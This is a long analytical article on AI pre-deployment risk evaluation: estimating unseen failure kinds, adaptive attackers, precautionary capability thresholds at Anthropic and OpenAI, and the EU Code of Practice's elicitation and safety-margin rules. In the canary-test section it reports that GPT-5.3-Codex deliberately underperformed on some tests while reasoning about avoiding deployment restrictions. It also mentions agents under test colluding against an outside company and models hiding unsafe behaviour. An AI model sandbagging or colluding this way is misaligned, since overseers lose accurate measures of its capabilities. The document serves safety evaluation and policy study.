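The method works because a kind that has appeared once could easily not have appeared at all. A kind with share p appears exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which for small p is almost the same as p(1 − p)^n, the kind's contribution to the unseen probability. Summing over all kinds gives an estimate that is slightly too high on average, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

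The estimate is too coarse to reveal a dangerous kind of prompt that appears once in 100 million uses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee whose margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. With a million observations and 95% confidence, the margin is at least 0.2 percentage points, or 20 million prompts in ten billion. The estimate is usually closer than that, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. But a kind of prompt that will appear only a hundred times in ten billion uses hardly affects a count from a million tests.

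The result also depends on what testers count as a kind. If they group all role-play attacks together, for example, far fewer kinds will appear only once than if they divide those attacks more finely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) compares descriptions of failures automatically and treats a failure as new if it is not similar enough to any earlier one. It then calculates an upper bound on the chance of a new kind, which remains valid whenever the testers decide to stop. In one experiment, this bound held at least 95% of the time, as intended. Bounds based on Good-Turing held every time, which suggests that they were higher than necessary.

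The count doesn't measure severity, so a low probability of seeing a new kind of input doesn't mean that input would be harmless. The count also includes only failures that the test could produce and the testers could recognise. In the July 2026 incident from the first section, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI's agents under test acted together against an outside company, which the evaluation was not designed for.

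### When the attacker chooses the inputs

All these methods for estimating risk on unseen inputs assume that test inputs and later inputs come from one fixed distribution. This may be roughly true of ordinary use for a while, but an attacker changes the distribution on purpose. A prompt that appears once in a hundred million ordinary requests can make up all of an attacker's requests once they have found it. If they publish it, thousands of other people can use it the same day.

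Finding a rare dangerous prompt may take far fewer attempts than its rarity suggests. Suppose the prompt depends on eight choices with ten options each, and only one of the hundred million combinations works. Someone guessing at random would need a hundred million attempts on average. An attacker who could tell from the model's replies when each choice was right would need at most 80. Models rarely reveal this much, but an attacker with a small part of this advantage would still do far better than chance. *CART* (2026) finds that adaptive search usually produces more failures than replaying fixed test cases, and exposes weaknesses that the fixed cases largely miss.

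Test prompts can pass a check that they resemble real ones and still lack rare, dangerous kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their tails. Their proof adds a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up only two in every N prompts. This barely changes the distribution as a whole, but it can arbitrarily raise the level that one prompt in N exceeds.

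They also describe a partial fix. If an evaluator knows that high-scoring prompts will be at most ρ times as common in use as in the test distribution, they can forecast for ρN queries instead of N. The change of distribution then no longer makes the forecast too low, though its other errors remain. In the example with eight choices, ρ would be more than a million, because the attacker succeeds once in 80 attempts instead of once in a hundred million. Nobody has a way to measure ρ for attackers who haven't appeared yet, so choosing a value means assuming a capability ceiling.

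Training on the expected change between testing and use can help if the developer has examples of it. In another version of the password experiment, the test contained only the mildest attacks and later use contained the stronger ones. This mismatch raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on prompts divided in the same way improved the forecast by a factor of about 59, almost as much as when test and use matched. But that training used samples of the stronger attacks, and developers have no samples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

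Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can settle a general-purpose model's probability of failure, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. He compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, since AI has no comparable failure records and conditions keep changing. Part of the risk comes from adversaries, and from models that might hide unsafe behaviour during a test.

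This problem affects the importance-sampling estimate for a single prompt less, because the chance of a harmful answer doesn't depend on who sent the prompt or why. An evaluator can search for dangerous prompts as an attacker would, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the worst ones produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues suggest using the estimates to guide the search itself, since a rise in the estimated probability from one in a billion to one in a million shows progress long before any harmful answer appears. The result would still be a ceiling only for attackers who search no better than the evaluator.

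## Treating a threshold as crossed when it cannot be ruled out

Developers who can't put a ceiling on what a model could do for an attacker still have to decide how to release it. In several of these decisions since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the precaution of applying the safeguards for a capability threshold when they couldn't rule out that the model had reached it. Under this rule, they can act without first proving the danger, but they still have to decide how much doubt is enough to require the safeguards.

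### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic wrote a version of this rule into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. Under the 2025 policy, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the next level of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined whether the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required it. Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it prepared the protections because it saw a growing risk that upcoming models would need them.

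As part of the decision, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of weapons information. It also adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

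Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models on questions about virology experiments. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent thought that it could help graduate students a great deal, but that its mistakes could still set semi-experienced people back by months.

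OpenAI made the designation because its earlier models had already been close to High. Each improvement since then looked minor, but OpenAI believed that enough of them could push a model over the threshold. The missing evidence was a direct test on novices. The laboratory trial with 153 novices ran that summer and could neither confirm nor rule out a moderate uplift.

Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. OpenAI could add these because it ran the agent on its own servers. It couldn't have done the same for gpt-oss, which it released that summer. For an open-weight model, full precaution means not publishing the weights. That may be one reason OpenAI relied on a comparison with o3 for gpt-oss, although it had just treated a system only somewhat better than o3 as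 High.

### Canary tests for hacking

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first High model in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on it. A model must pass all three to count as possibly High, but passing doesn't prove that it is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks on defended targets.

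GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. It still failed one of the scenarios that required evading defences, and it solved none of the challenges in a separate set by Irregular that tests planning across several stages of an attack. OpenAI therefore lacked evidence that the model could run a whole operation against a well-defended target.

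The canary tests make the rule more precise, but a small difference in scores can decide the outcome. OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because the model wasn't consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the gap is about three successes in 102, which could easily be chance. The two models differ more clearly on the network attacks.

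Canary tests also depend on the model doing its best. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. As one precaution against underestimates, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR usually scores cheating as a failure, which errs toward underestimating what a model can do.

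The designation brought in monitoring of conversations, penalties that accumulate per account, and a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. People who often use the riskier functions must verify their identity to keep access to them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company also sends some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model. The distinction between treating a model as High and finding that it is High was lost almost immediately. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the new model the first that "hits" High, while the company's announcement said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

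### GPT-6 Astra, from suspicion to finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra could break into many well-defended systems without human help. It nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

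The firm designation followed on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the new evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the Chrome component that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it also found a way to take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

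These examples are strong evidence because a working attack demonstrates the ability directly. They don't quite match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems and no human intervention. OpenAI published examples from one browser and one operating system, and it didn't say how much the experts had guided the model, so outsiders can't tell how far Astra exceeds the threshold.

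OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also added monitors that can stop the model from taking unauthorised actions, since an attacker isn't the only possible source of harm. OpenAI (2026) again described the model as the first to reach Critical when releasing it in September as GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the company's April 2025 revision, noted that the framework didn't yet specify what safeguards reaching Critical would require.

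### The threat actors in the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 covering known weapons and CB-2 covering novel ones.

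| Threshold | Assumed user | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | A novice | Give meaningful help in creating a known biological threat |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Help significantly in obtaining and using a known weapon |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Replace that specialist in developing a novel weapon, from design to use |
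| OpenAI High, cyber | Not specified | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Not specified | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carry out a novel attack from a general goal |

Each biology threshold sets a ceiling by describing the people a model might help. CB-1 concerns many people who each lack most of the necessary skills, while CB-2 concerns a few teams that have nearly everything they need. A model can be very useful to one group and not the other, so evidence about novices doesn't settle whether a model has crossed CB-2. OpenAI also tests biology models with experts who try to design novel threats. For ChatGPT Agent, the experts found no significant uplift beyond existing resources and rated none of the attempts as Critical.

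The cyber thresholds describe the target and the amount of human help rather than the attacker's skill. If a model needs only a general goal, the skill of the person giving it hardly matters, and the model might pursue such a goal without being asked. Thresholds defined this way are easier to test because evaluators don't have to find people who resemble the attacker.

### Why Anthropic put Mythos 5 below CB-2

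In June 2026, Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

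These two statements are compatible because CB-2 measures whether a model can replace experts. Suppose a well-funded team already has a leading specialist, and the model halves the time the work takes. The team has become more dangerous, but the model hasn't replaced anyone. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. It also thought the model might replace a leading expert in a few areas, but not in most of those a complete project needs. The threshold therefore leaves out uplift that could raise the risk considerably.

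The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long.

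Six pairs are too few to show much about specialists. If specialist knowledge made no difference, there would be a 20% chance that the two best pairs were both generalists (3/6 × 2/5). No pair worked without the model, so the exercise also can't show that specialists would have won without it. But the result is more worrying for a worst-case evaluator than for someone estimating an average effect, because two generalist pairs produced better plans than people with rare expertise.

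Anthropic also gave weight to a test in which models predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 had the best median score in every version of the test, and misleading training data did not affect it the way it affected other models. In a related test on RNA sequences, its average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people. The main version allowed one million tokens per attempt, less than half of AISI's low cap for a single hacking task. Mythos 5 improved on most measures when Anthropic gave it more time, more tokens and reports from earlier attempts, so its standard score may understate what a patient team could get from it.

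There are also good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist throughout a project. Reviewers found that it rarely had original ideas and tended to make designs too complicated. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway. In a separate exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, planned a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

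Some of Anthropic's other reasons are weaker. It discounted impressive test results partly because getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both science and language models. That justifies expecting less from a novice, but a well-resourced team can hire people with both. Anthropic also listed as a limitation that it couldn't check whether the model's biological designs would work, but this leaves open the possibility that they would. With Astra, OpenAI could run the attacks to see whether they worked. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a biological weapon, so doubts about CB-2 may last much longer.

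Anthropic described Mythos 5 as near the threshold. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4, a model that close would have needed the higher protections, because Anthropic had not shown that it was far below the threshold. In 2026 Anthropic instead judged which side of the threshold the model was on, then added safeguards anyway. New classifiers detect advanced biology requests to Fable 5 and either block them or pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A programme gives vetted users access to the full biological capabilities.

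Anthropic did not change its protection of the weights in the same way. It kept its ASL-3 security, designed mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. It acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the unrestricted model, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were prioritising this. Its safeguards are therefore weakest against some of the actors the model would help most. Anthropic has since placed two more models in CB-1 but not CB-2: Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", Mythos 5.1 in September.

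### The cost of each error

A developer can mistakenly leave a dangerous model without safeguards or restrict one that is below the threshold. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the loss from missing a crossing, and R the loss from a needless restriction.

| Decision | Model has crossed | Model has not crossed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the safeguards | 0 | R | (1 − p) × R |
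| Leave them off | M | 0 | p × M |

Precaution has the lower expected loss when p is greater than R/(R + M), where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, R is the loss from a needless restriction, and M is the loss from missing a crossing. If M is 9 times R, precaution is better once p exceeds 10%. If M is 99 times R, it is better once p exceeds 1%. Someone who saw a 20% chance that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would favour the full safeguards if M were more than four times R.

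The table leaves out that safeguards inconvenience legitimate users even when the model is dangerous, and that they stop only some attackers. If safeguards prevent a share e of the harm, precaution is worthwhile when p is greater than R/(eM). If they prevent half the harm and a miss is 99 times as harmful as the restriction, the minimum p rises from 1% to about 2%.

The formula gives a probability cutoff, which "cannot rule out" lacks. Taken literally, the phrase covers any probability above zero, and no finite test can bring the probability down to zero. Canary tests give it a practical meaning, since a developer can treat the threshold as ruled out when its model fails any of them, but this rule may not be strict enough. As an invented example, suppose a developer starts with a 20% belief that its model is over the threshold. Models over the threshold pass all the canary tests 95% of the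 time, and models below it pass them all 20% of the time. After a pass, the probability rises to 54%. After a failure, it falls to 1.5%, which is still above the 1% at which precaution is justified if a miss does 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary precaution. The developer could therefore follow its canary rule exactly and still take too much risk.

### Defenders and researchers

Safeguards against hacking also hinder people who look for flaws in order to fix them. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends users of Fable 5 to the weaker model. Anthropic says it favoured broad coverage so that it could launch sooner, and plans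 to make the classifiers more precise.

In cybersecurity, restricting a model can itself create a security risk. If a restriction keeps defenders from fixing a flaw, an attacker with another model may find it, so R is larger than the inconvenience to users. OpenAI expects powerful cyber capabilities to spread quickly, which makes any delay for defenders more harmful. Restrictions in biology can slow medical research, but they are less likely to leave an existing weakness open to attack.

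Developers reply that they can restrict access selectively. Vetted defenders and researchers get fuller access, and others often get an answer from an older model instead of a refusal. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra answers harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. That claim comes from OpenAI's own tests and covers requests in general, so it doesn't show how much security work the safeguards block. Vetting also favours established organisations over students and independent researchers without credentials.

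### Doubt that never ends

A company can keep saying indefinitely that it "cannot rule out" a danger. When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology in August 2025, it repeated almost exactly the wording it had used for ChatGPT Agent. It was still treating new models as High when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1. It would classify such a model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The option to remove safeguards seems unlikely to matter much for new models, because each is usually more capable than the last.

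A precaution that stays in place for years may have been right if the models really are becoming more dangerous. Doubts can also end, as they did for Astra after 25 days. But a threshold that every new model may have crossed no longer helps a developer tell models apart, and the important decisions then depend on the next threshold. This has already happened with CB-2 and with the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

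One alternative is to rely less on a single threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some domains. More levels allow developers to increase protection gradually, but they also create more boundaries where the evidence may be unclear.

### The developer as its own judge

The same company builds the model, chooses the tests, sets the threshold and profits from the release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership review the results. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Outsiders often can't check the safeguards. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* objects that outsiders would find it practically impossible to disprove any claim by OpenAI to have met its own security standard for High models.

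In the developers' defence, the precautionary rule makes less depend on their judgement. A company that wanted to avoid restrictions would do better to insist on proof of danger, but OpenAI and Anthropic accepted restrictions without it. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT Agent a significant step. Outside groups supplied part of the evidence. SecureBio tested ChatGPT Agent, Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and Deloitte specialists examined Mythos 5.

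This defence is stronger when a developer invokes the rule than when it decides not to, which is when a company has the most to gain from a favourable reading of the evidence. Anthropic published its evidence on both sides of CB-2, so readers can disagree with its conclusion, but it didn't give a probability or say what score would have changed that conclusion. A developer could commit in advance to which results would count as ruling out a threshold, and let an outside group decide whether the model had met them. The European Union's rules instead call for a safety margin, so that a model close to a threshold isn't assumed to be below it.

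## The European Union's rule on matching misuse actors and keeping a safety margin

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own thresholds and can rewrite them. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice drafted by independent experts. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the assumed capability ceiling into rules. Developers have to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, then leave a safety margin for whatever the tests missed.

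### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The Code is voluntary, although the AI Act is binding. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed. The list includes no Chinese developer of a leading model.

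The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, but following it isn't conclusive proof. Signatories can withdraw at any time. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show by other means that they comply. The Commission expects them to explain how, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information.

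The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission's AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

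The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so they don't show how strictly the Commission will interpret the rules on elicitation or margins.

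### Appendix 3.2: eliciting as well as the attacker

Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the chapter's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Developers have to minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. They can do this by adjusting the computing power, scaffold and tools, writing better prompts or training the model further. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and the tools and scaffolds they expect ordinary users to have.

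This rule turns the relative bound from the first section into a duty. Barnett and Thiergart wanted evaluators to be better than attackers at eliciting a model's capabilities, while the Code's explicit minimum is to be as good. But the developer writes the scenarios that determine which attackers count, and the chapter requires only that these scenarios be "appropriate" in number and detail. If a developer's only biology scenario features a lone novice, the minimum is to elicit as well as that novice would.

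The developer's choice of attacker has some limits. Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For weapons and cyberattacks, the chapter covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the harm they can do. A developer probably can't assess that increase in harm without a scenario in which the attackers are already capable. The state-of-the-art requirement also applies whoever the attacker is, so a developer couldn't justify weak elicitation just by assuming a weak attacker.

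Under the chapter, evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough computing power for long runs and repeated attempts. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The chapter sets no token budget, although AISI's cyber tests show how much a score can depend on it.

### Measure 4.1: tiers and a safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, developers define risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in their own policies. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Developers explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, then apply them with a safety margin.

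The safety margin must be "appropriate" and account for three kinds of uncertainty. Capabilities may improve after the assessment, for instance because someone builds a better scaffold. The assessment may be wrong, and here the chapter mentions under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Attackers may also get around safeguards or switch them off. These are most of the reasons the ceilings in earlier sections turned out too low, but the chapter gives no figure for the margin or method for calculating it.

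CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers set their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance. This gives limited protection against relaxing the standard just before a release, because a developer can still update its framework, the document that contains the tiers, as long as it records what changed and why.

Some companies' policies also allow weaker safeguards than the tiers require when a release poses little marginal risk, the argument OpenAI used for gpt-oss. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that companies may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

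### How the margin can reverse a decision

Suppose a model scores 35% on a test of hacking skills, and the developer's unacceptable tier begins at 50%. The model is 15 points below the tier, so without a safety margin the developer can release it. That decision changes if better elicitation would raise the score by a factor of at least 50/35, or about 1.43.

Suppose the developer also has a record of how accurate its tests were for four earlier models. The best scores anyone later got from those models were 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 times the developer's own, an average of 1.375 times.

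| How the developer sets the margin | Adjusted score | Below the 50% tier? |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 35% | Yes |
| Average past error | 48% | Yes |
| Average past error, plus 5 points for later improvements in tools | 53% | No |
| Largest past error | 63% | No |

Measure 4.1 rules out the first row. The second is doubtful because it doesn't allow for later improvements, but a developer could argue that the past errors already include those improvements, since outsiders achieved the higher scores after release. All the other rows take account of the historical record, and the Code doesn't settle which of them is right.

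The average past error is too low for a worst-case ceiling. One of the four past errors was large enough to reverse this decision, so a developer who uses the average accepts roughly a one-in-four chance of being wrong, though four models are too few to estimate that chance well. The largest past error isn't a firm limit either, since GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows rose by a factor of 20 with a better scaffold and repeated attempts.

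The result also depends on how the developer combines its allowances. Suppose it allows 10 points for under-elicitation and 8 for later improvements. Adding them gives 53%, which is in the unacceptable tier. Treating them as independent random errors gives a combined allowance of √(10² + 8²), or about 13 points, and a result of 48%. Adding seems better here, because under-elicitation and later improvements push in the same direction and can't be expected to cancel out.

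A score in the unacceptable tier doesn't always prevent a release. Under Measure 4.2, the developer can add safeguards or restrict access, then assess the risk again. It then needs a safety margin for the safeguards as well. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests in testing but only 95% once attackers have learned to disguise them, five times as many harmful requests get through.

### Measure 6.1: the attackers that security must withstand

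Measure 6.1 concerns people who might steal a model rather than misuse it through the normal service. Each developer must set a "Security Goal" specifying which threat actors its security must withstand. The goal resembles the design basis threat for nuclear plants, except that the developer, not the regulator, writes it.

Under the chapter, the goal must cover non-state attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, including employees, infiltrators and the model itself. It covers states only if the developer counts them among its "other expected threat actors". Anthropic's security for Mythos 5, which it designed mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, seems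 close to this minimum.

The chapter describes thieves in detail but leaves misuse actors undefined, which is odd because a group that steals a model presumably means to use it. Such a group would also have the weights, so it could remove refusals and run the model without filters. To be consistent, a developer would therefore elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the thieves it is guarding against. If the thieves spent half of their €1 million on wages, the other half would pay for more than 5,000 attempts at a simulated company network, at AISI's cost of about $85 per attempt.

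Models less capable than an existing open-weight model are exempt from the security requirements, because an attacker could download the open-weight model instead. These requirements also end when a developer publishes a model's weights. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends entirely on the elicitation done and the safety margin kept before release.

### Measure 7.2: justifying the margin

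Before releasing a model, a developer has to give the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain in the report why the risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins, and to list foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. In the example, one condition could be that someone publishes a scaffold that raises scores on similar tests by more than 40%. The developer would then have to update the report.

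This may be the most useful of the four provisions, because a developer can't easily state what would defeat its argument without revealing which attacker it had in mind. Measure 7.3 adds a description of how the developer elicited the model and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples could reveal a badly broken scaffold but not a faulty tool that makes the model fail one task in fifty, though the AI Office can ask for more samples.

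The public sees much less, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. METR had a similar problem with OpenAI's undisclosed biology thresholds, which the AI Office could now demand to see.

Developers can skip parts of the process if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 in much the same way. The rule also requires that the new model have no known differences from the older one, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. An open-weight model would probably fail this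 condition if the older model is closed.

### What developers report

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' public reports with Appendix 3.2 and found that three of the developers described elicitation.

| Developer and model | Repeated attempts | Other elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 on a long virology test | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, tools, prompts revised after failures, and a version without refusals for weapons tests |
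| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 in cyber tests | Tools in cyber tests. Further training, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant", without saying in which tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 in cyber tests | Scaffolds, tools and prompting, with different time limits for AI research tasks |

The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". The omission is most notable for xAI, which signed the chapter. It doesn't prove that xAI broke the rules, since the company may have tested more than it published, and Grok 4, the model in the comparison, came out before the rules took effect.

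The three detailed entries describe techniques but don't identify the misuse actors the developer was trying to match. They are also hard to compare. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 23% with 5 attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. The same model could fall on either side of a 50% tier depending on which developer's number of attempts the evaluator used. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports the same difficulty in biology, where developers use different methods, baselines and formats. It also finds that evaluations less consistently cover programmes for trusted users, who often get a model with fewer restrictions.

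The developers' own frameworks include measures that resemble a margin, such as OpenAI's canary tests for hacking and the safeguards Google DeepMind applies before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic's decision to place Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel biological weapons could satisfy Measure 4.1 if the added safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable with a margin, but Anthropic's public documents don't quantify a margin. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published an account of how its safety work fits the Code.

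METR (2025) wrote an example framework for developers, based mainly on the chapter, but warned that it did not believe the example was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could copy the example's structure and fill in the blanks without having a good argument for the margin it chose.

### Fixed buffers, and what replaced them

Developers used to quantify part of the safety margin. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests each time a model's effective training compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold. Anthropic meant the tests to give warning while the dangerous level was still about a sixfold increase away. If a model narrowly passed, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be about a factor of 1.5 below that level. OpenAI's first Preparedness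 Framework, also from 2023, called for tests after every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase.

These rules were easy to check, but they measured only one source of new capability. The best time horizon AISI measured rose sevenfold when the models could use more tokens, without any extra training. A sixfold increase in training compute may also add little to one dangerous skill and a lot to another.

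In 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a judgement about whether a model was far enough below the threshold, supported by an informal forecast of how much results might improve before the next round of tests. The Code leaves even more to developers' judgement. They choose when to run lighter tests, and can define those points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the computing power available when the model runs. They must complete a full assessment before release, and must usually update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months.

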